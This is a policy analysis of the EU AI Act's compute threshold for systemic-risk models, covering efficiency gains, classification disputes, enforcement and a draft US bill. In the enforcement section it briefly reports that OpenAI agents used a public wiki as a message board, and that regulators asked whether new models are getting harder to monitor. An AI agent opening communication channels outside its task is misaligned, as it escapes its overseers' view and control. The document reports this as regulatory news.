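That is only partly reassuring, because a model's danger does not depend on its rank. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as one of the world's best models had been in February. If Z.ai built it on GLM-5's base model, further training would have had to add almost half as much compute again to cross the threshold. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. AISI sees some value in the delay before open models match the best closed ones, because defenders can use the closed models in the meantime. But AISI's measurements show the delay shrinking from six to ten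 months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. DeepSeek's latest models provide an unusually clean comparison, because the company tested three of its pre-trained base models in the same way:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.2 (3.7 × 10^24) | V4-Flash (2.5 × 10^24) | V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24) |
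|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 65.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| Simple-QA Verified | short factual questions | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric | recall of facts | 27.1% | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 60.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| BigCodeBench | programming | 63.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| LongBench-V2 | understanding long texts | 40.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with about a third less compute. It scored lower on MATH and BigCodeBench but higher on some other mathematics and programming tests. These results support the view that the number of capable models a fixed threshold misses grows each year. Moonshot claims a larger gain in compute efficiency, of about 2.5 times between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. At that rate, matching a model trained on 10^25 FLOP with K2's methods would take 4 × 10^24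 FLOP with K3's methods, and 1.6 × 10^24 a year later.

But V4-Pro and V4-Flash share most of their methods and data and differ mainly in scale. With almost four times the compute, V4-Pro did much better at recalling facts and better on every other test in the table. A large developer can use the same improvements as a small one and apply them to far more operations. If everyone became 2.5 times as efficient, a developer with 50 times a smaller one's compute would still have 50 times the effective compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how efficiency gains let more developers reach a given level of capability, while those with the most compute tend to reach new levels first.

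Chinese developers' behaviour fits this account. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not afford to "simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Yet it more than tripled the active parameters for K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary, the company reasoned that open models had advanced quickly in reinforcement learning but barely in pre-training scale, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless they caught up in scale too. DeepSeek likewise used almost three times as many operations to pre-train V4-Pro as to pre-train V3.

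Larger scale does not guarantee better performance, as Grok 4 did not clearly outperform GPT-5. Smaller models can also make up for some of the difference by reasoning longer before they answer, which adds nothing to their training compute. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with its longest reasoning, matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tasks, though not on knowledge or the hardest agent tasks.

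Both accounts of efficiency can be true. Compute remains a fairly good guide to which developers will reach a new capability first, but it is a poor guide, and a worse one every year, to how capable a model below 10^25 FLOP can be.

### Compute as a first filter

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. They saw the same practical advantages in compute as the Act's drafters, and also argued that a high threshold spares small developers because large runs are expensive. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They thought regulators should use it as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination, and not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

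Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used can improve it without a larger training run. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the 6PD formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of that.

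DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Hooker's paper, and its lead over Llama 3.1 405B supports her description of the problem. But Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute ranks models accurately, and a filter can be useful even if it makes mistakes, so a capable model below the threshold is not enough to refute them.

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than catching a weak one, because later tests can clear the weak model, while the dangerous one may not be tested further. A first filter should therefore be low enough to miss very little, and 10^25 FLOP looks too high for that now that GLM-5 and the DeepSeek-V3 family have come so close to the leading models while staying below that threshold.

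Lowering the threshold would have limited benefit. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover V3, Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 but still miss V4-Flash, and Kimi K2, at 2.98 × 10^24, would become a new borderline case. It would also cover Falcon 180B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, none of which is close to the most advanced models today. The Commission would have many more models to examine, and efficiency gains would soon put new models below the lower threshold.

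Kumar and Manning found in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Counts* (2025) that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch a fairly steady number of models each year, while the number above 10^25 FLOP would keep growing. This moving threshold would keep the class small, but it would miss capable models more often. The largest known run, Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. V4-Pro would be far below that, and K3 would also be below it unless Moonshot trained it on more than 80 trillion tokens.

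## How a disputed classification is decided

Disputes over how to classify individual models go through Article 52 of the EU AI Act. A provider whose model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission can add a model that is below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to handle both kinds of case.

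### From the first estimate to the decision

A provider must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The same deadline applies if the provider later learns that the total has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

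6 × (100 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

The company would report this as 1.1 × 10^25. With 4,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the run would take 79 days. If the company made its estimate on 1 March and started training on 1 April, the timetable would be:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
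| 1 April | Pre-training starts |
| 13 June | The total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 19 June | Pre-training ends |

The Act lets a provider present its arguments against classification "with its notification". In this example, the arguments would be due three months before there was a finished model to test. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of benchmark results, such as extrapolations from smaller models, as well as actual scores.

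The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission has to send it a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

The provider's duties continue while it waits for a decision. As the guidelines are worded, the company in the example would have to meet the systemic-risk duties from about 13 June, even if the Commission was still considering its case. If the Commission then accepted the arguments, the duties would end on the day it informed the company.

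Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which could easily happen if it extended reinforcement learning and the model improved a lot. The Commission can also reverse the acceptance if the original information was seriously incomplete or misleading. It is less clear how a provider could reopen a rejection. The guidelines don't describe a way to try again, though the provider could challenge the decision in the EU courts.

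### A weak model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose that the finished model is far behind the leaders. On the scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, say that it would score 600. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task would be about 45 times as high. The guidelines give some of the provider's possible arguments much more weight than others:

| What the provider could offer | How it counts | Paragraphs |
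|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, actual or forecast, far below the best models | The main evidence | 34, 35, 39 |
| Compute only 10% above the threshold | In the provider's favour | 39 |
| Details of the design, data, training methods, tool use and context length | Supporting evidence, which the Commission strongly advises providers to include | 35 |
| Safeguards that the provider has built or plans to build | Not a ground for leaving the class | 40 |
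| A small number of users | Not addressed | none |

The rule on safeguards makes sense because a model that could help with a cyberattack but refuses to do so still has the capability, and someone may find a way around the refusal. The provider can instead use the safeguards to meet its duty to reduce systemic risks.

It would be harder for a company to argue that its model has too few users to pose a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, but it also covers foreseeable harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that notifies before training would also have no user numbers to cite.

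This provider should have a good case. Its model used only about 2% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run, so the figure is weak evidence that the model is among the most advanced. A provider with a model like V4-Pro would find that case harder to make, because the guidelines do not specify how far behind a model has to be, so it is unclear whether eight months is enough.

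A provider contesting a classification benefits from low benchmark scores, although developers normally want high ones. It could get low scores by testing the model without tools or with too little time to reason. The Commission can guard against this by demanding access to the model and running its own tests.

Under the Act, successful challenges are supposed to be exceptional, but that assumption looks out of date. If tens of models pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, many will be well behind the leaders because the leaders' training runs are so much larger. The Commission will then have to either accept many challenges or apply its strictest duties to models that do not meet the definition of high-impact capabilities.

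Providers may find it easier to dispute the classification of old models than of newer ones. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". If Meta notified the Commission of Llama 3.1 405B around the August 2027 deadline for older models, it would probably compare the model with the leading models of 2027, which would clearly be more capable. But if a provider notified the Commission of a leading model in 2026, the guidelines don't provide for another comparison once that model falls behind.

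### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can place a model in the class on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. It has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the Commission's July 2026 announcement.

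To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this judgement, without weights or a minimum number that a model has to meet. The table applies them to DeepSeek-V3.2, which has had about half the threshold's compute:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
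|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 671 billion, about 37 billion of them active |
| Quality or size of the dataset | about 16.6 trillion tokens |
| Amount of training compute | at least 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Types of input and output | text |
| Benchmarks, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | comparable to GPT-5 according to DeepSeek; trained for web search and programming |
| Reach in the EU market | popular with companies, but nobody has a full count |
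| Number of registered end-users | DeepSeek knows the figure for its own services |

Parameter count and dataset size are weak indicators of danger by themselves. A designation would more likely rest on what the model can do and how widely people use it.

The case on capabilities depends a lot on the version. At release, DeepSeek's V3 mainly answered questions and wrote code. Its successors can use tools and work through longer tasks, and the European Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be "decisive" in a designation. But in the outside tests of 2025, V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 at hacking, so DeepSeek could argue that its models' capabilities were not equivalent where it mattered most.

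A model's reach could also justify designation, since the Act allows designation for equivalent capabilities or equivalent impact. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This presumption is easy to apply when a company sells access to a closed model and has a list of customers, but it works badly for an open model, because businesses can download the parameters and run them on their own computers without registering with the developer.

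There is plenty of evidence that companies use these models, but not enough to count how many do. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. It also describes Siemens building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, which could bring them to many companies that have never dealt with Alibaba. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are also widely used in the United States, and that much of this use is hard to track.

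The Commission could still rely on reach without proving that 10,000 businesses had registered, because the number only triggers a presumption. But a designation based on impact alone would be easier to attack in court. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, so a provider could argue that a model without such capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk, however many people use it. The Commission could answer that Article 51 mentions impact separately, which would be pointless if high-impact capabilities were always required. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

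In its 2025 analysis *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider a mainstream app like DeepSeek for designation, regardless of its compute. It seems right that the Commission would be interested, but an app's popularity is only one part of the case for designating the model behind it.

Timing is another obstacle to designating the V3 family. V3.2 may share V3's August 2027 deadline, so a designation before then might achieve little. That deadline would not apply to V4-Flash, which came out in April 2026 after a new pre-training run and used about a quarter of the threshold's compute.

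### Two ways to designate DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. For V4-Pro, whose count runs from 9.7 × 10^24 to about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP depending on what it includes, both kinds of designation are possible:

| | For failure to notify | Under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | The model met the condition for high-impact capabilities and the provider broke its duty to notify | Equivalent capabilities or impact |
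| When the duties begin | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Fine for not notifying | Possible | No |

Annex XIII would probably be the easier choice because the Commission would not have to prove which side of the threshold V4-Pro was on, and DeepSeek could not rely on the 30% error that the guidelines allow. The disadvantage is that DeepSeek would have no extra obligations for the months before the decision.

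A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The request must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. New releases from competitors should count as new reasons, since a model can stop being among the most advanced without changing.

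### What the Commission has said about DeepSeek and the threshold

DeepSeek led the Commission to reconsider the threshold almost immediately. In 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that many models were probably already above the threshold. He concluded that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

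No single compute threshold can solve both problems Regnier described, which is probably why he also mentioned benchmarks. Raising the threshold would leave more of the efficient models below it, and lowering it would bring in more weak ones.

Today only compute triggers the duty to notify. If the Commission adopted a delegated act under which a certain benchmark score also triggered the presumption, a developer in DeepSeek's position would have to notify the Commission, which would no longer have to find the model itself.

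The Commission requested research on alternatives to the compute threshold. According to its in-house research centre (JRC, 2025), a pool of outside experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to classify models and when they might pose systemic risks. They produced six reports, including the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues and one on a framework for categorising models. The guidelines of July 2025 drew on this work but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

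As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have updated the threshold. If it adopted a delegated act in early January 2027, the new rule could take effect in April, or in July if the Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections. July would be just before the deadline for older models.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the office, according to press accounts cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

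Four of the Commission's powers matter for a disputed classification:

| Article | Power | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Obtain chip-hours, token counts and records of synthetic data |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Check whether a supposedly weak model really is weak |
| 93 | Order compliance, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Act against a provider that ignores its duties |
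| 101 | Impose fines | Punish a false or misleading answer about compute, as well as breaches of the main duties |

These powers let the Commission investigate a borderline model thoroughly, but it may not have the staff to investigate many. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

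The best-known enforcement work so far has concerned companies whose leading models are not borderline cases. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, so OpenAI seems to accept that at least one of its models is in that class. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details that autumn, including how many incidents had happened and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

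There is still no sign of a public decision on a close case. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, announced a designation under Annex XIII, or announced a ruling on a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption. A provider could have contested its classification in private, but the list should eventually show which models are classified as posing systemic risk.

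On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a law on online services that is separate from the AI Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It does not classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

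Some campaigners worry that the Commission relies too heavily on what providers tell it. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute use. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. This is a fair complaint for models near the threshold, because outside estimates are rarely precise enough to expose a small error.

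### How Chinese developers have responded

The Act can apply to developers based in China, because under the guidelines a company can place a model on the Union market by offering it as a free download. No leading Chinese developer appears to have said publicly whether it considers any of its models to be in the systemic-risk class.

The evidence about Chinese developers' general attitude to the Union's AI rules is indirect. By early August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the Union's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Huxiu reports that none of the main Chinese model developers had signed, and that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned signatory it could name. The labelling code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and neither code affects whether a model is in the systemic-risk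 class.

Huxiu attributes the Chinese companies' absence to a dilemma. Closer cooperation with European regulators could help them sell in Europe, but might also cause trouble at home over exporting advanced models. Staying away keeps their options open for now, but will probably bring closer scrutiny later. This is one commentator's explanation, and the companies may simply have been waiting to see how strictly the Commission would enforce the law.

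### A draft American law with the same threshold

The 10^25 figure became controversial in the United States in October 2026, when a draft AI safety bill circulated in Congress. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP in the laws of California and New York.

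David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the threshold on 17 October. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He expects the rules to cost small developers relatively more and so to help large companies like Anthropic.

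Sacks is right that the 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer singles out frontier models. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much compute, and a training run just above the threshold costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

His claim about most of Silicon Valley is harder to support. Most start-ups build on other companies' models and never pay for a pre-training run of that size. The bill would affect them mainly if it added the original model's compute to the total of anyone who fine-tuned it. A start-up that made small changes to Llama 3.1 405B would then be far above the threshold, whereas in Europe it would usually not become the provider. Press accounts give the draft's compute figure but do not mention a rule on modified models, a minimum company revenue or a procedure for contesting a classification. Any of these could change the burden on small companies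 more than moving the threshold would.

Amodei bases his case for federal legislation on the dangers of advanced AI, including biological attacks, mass job losses and the loss of human control. These are reasons to pass a law, but they don't justify the 10^25 threshold that Sacks objects to. A better defence of that number would be that efficient models can become dangerous with a fraction of the compute used by the leading models, so a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. This defence would be much stronger if the bill also gave developers of weak models a quick way to get an exemption.

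If Congress adopted the figure and counted compute as the European guidelines do, the models close to the threshold would divide roughly as follows:

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | above 10^25 after 16 trillion tokens | Very probably |
| GLM-4, Pangu Ultra, Metabrain | 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25 | Probably |
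| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | 3.0 to 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

A simpler American rule that counted only pre-training, using the 6PD formula, would leave out V4-Pro. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly leave out every model in the table. Kimi K3, for example, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. Congress would then have addressed most of Sacks's objection, but the law would not cover the strongest Chinese open models, which worry many of the same politicians.
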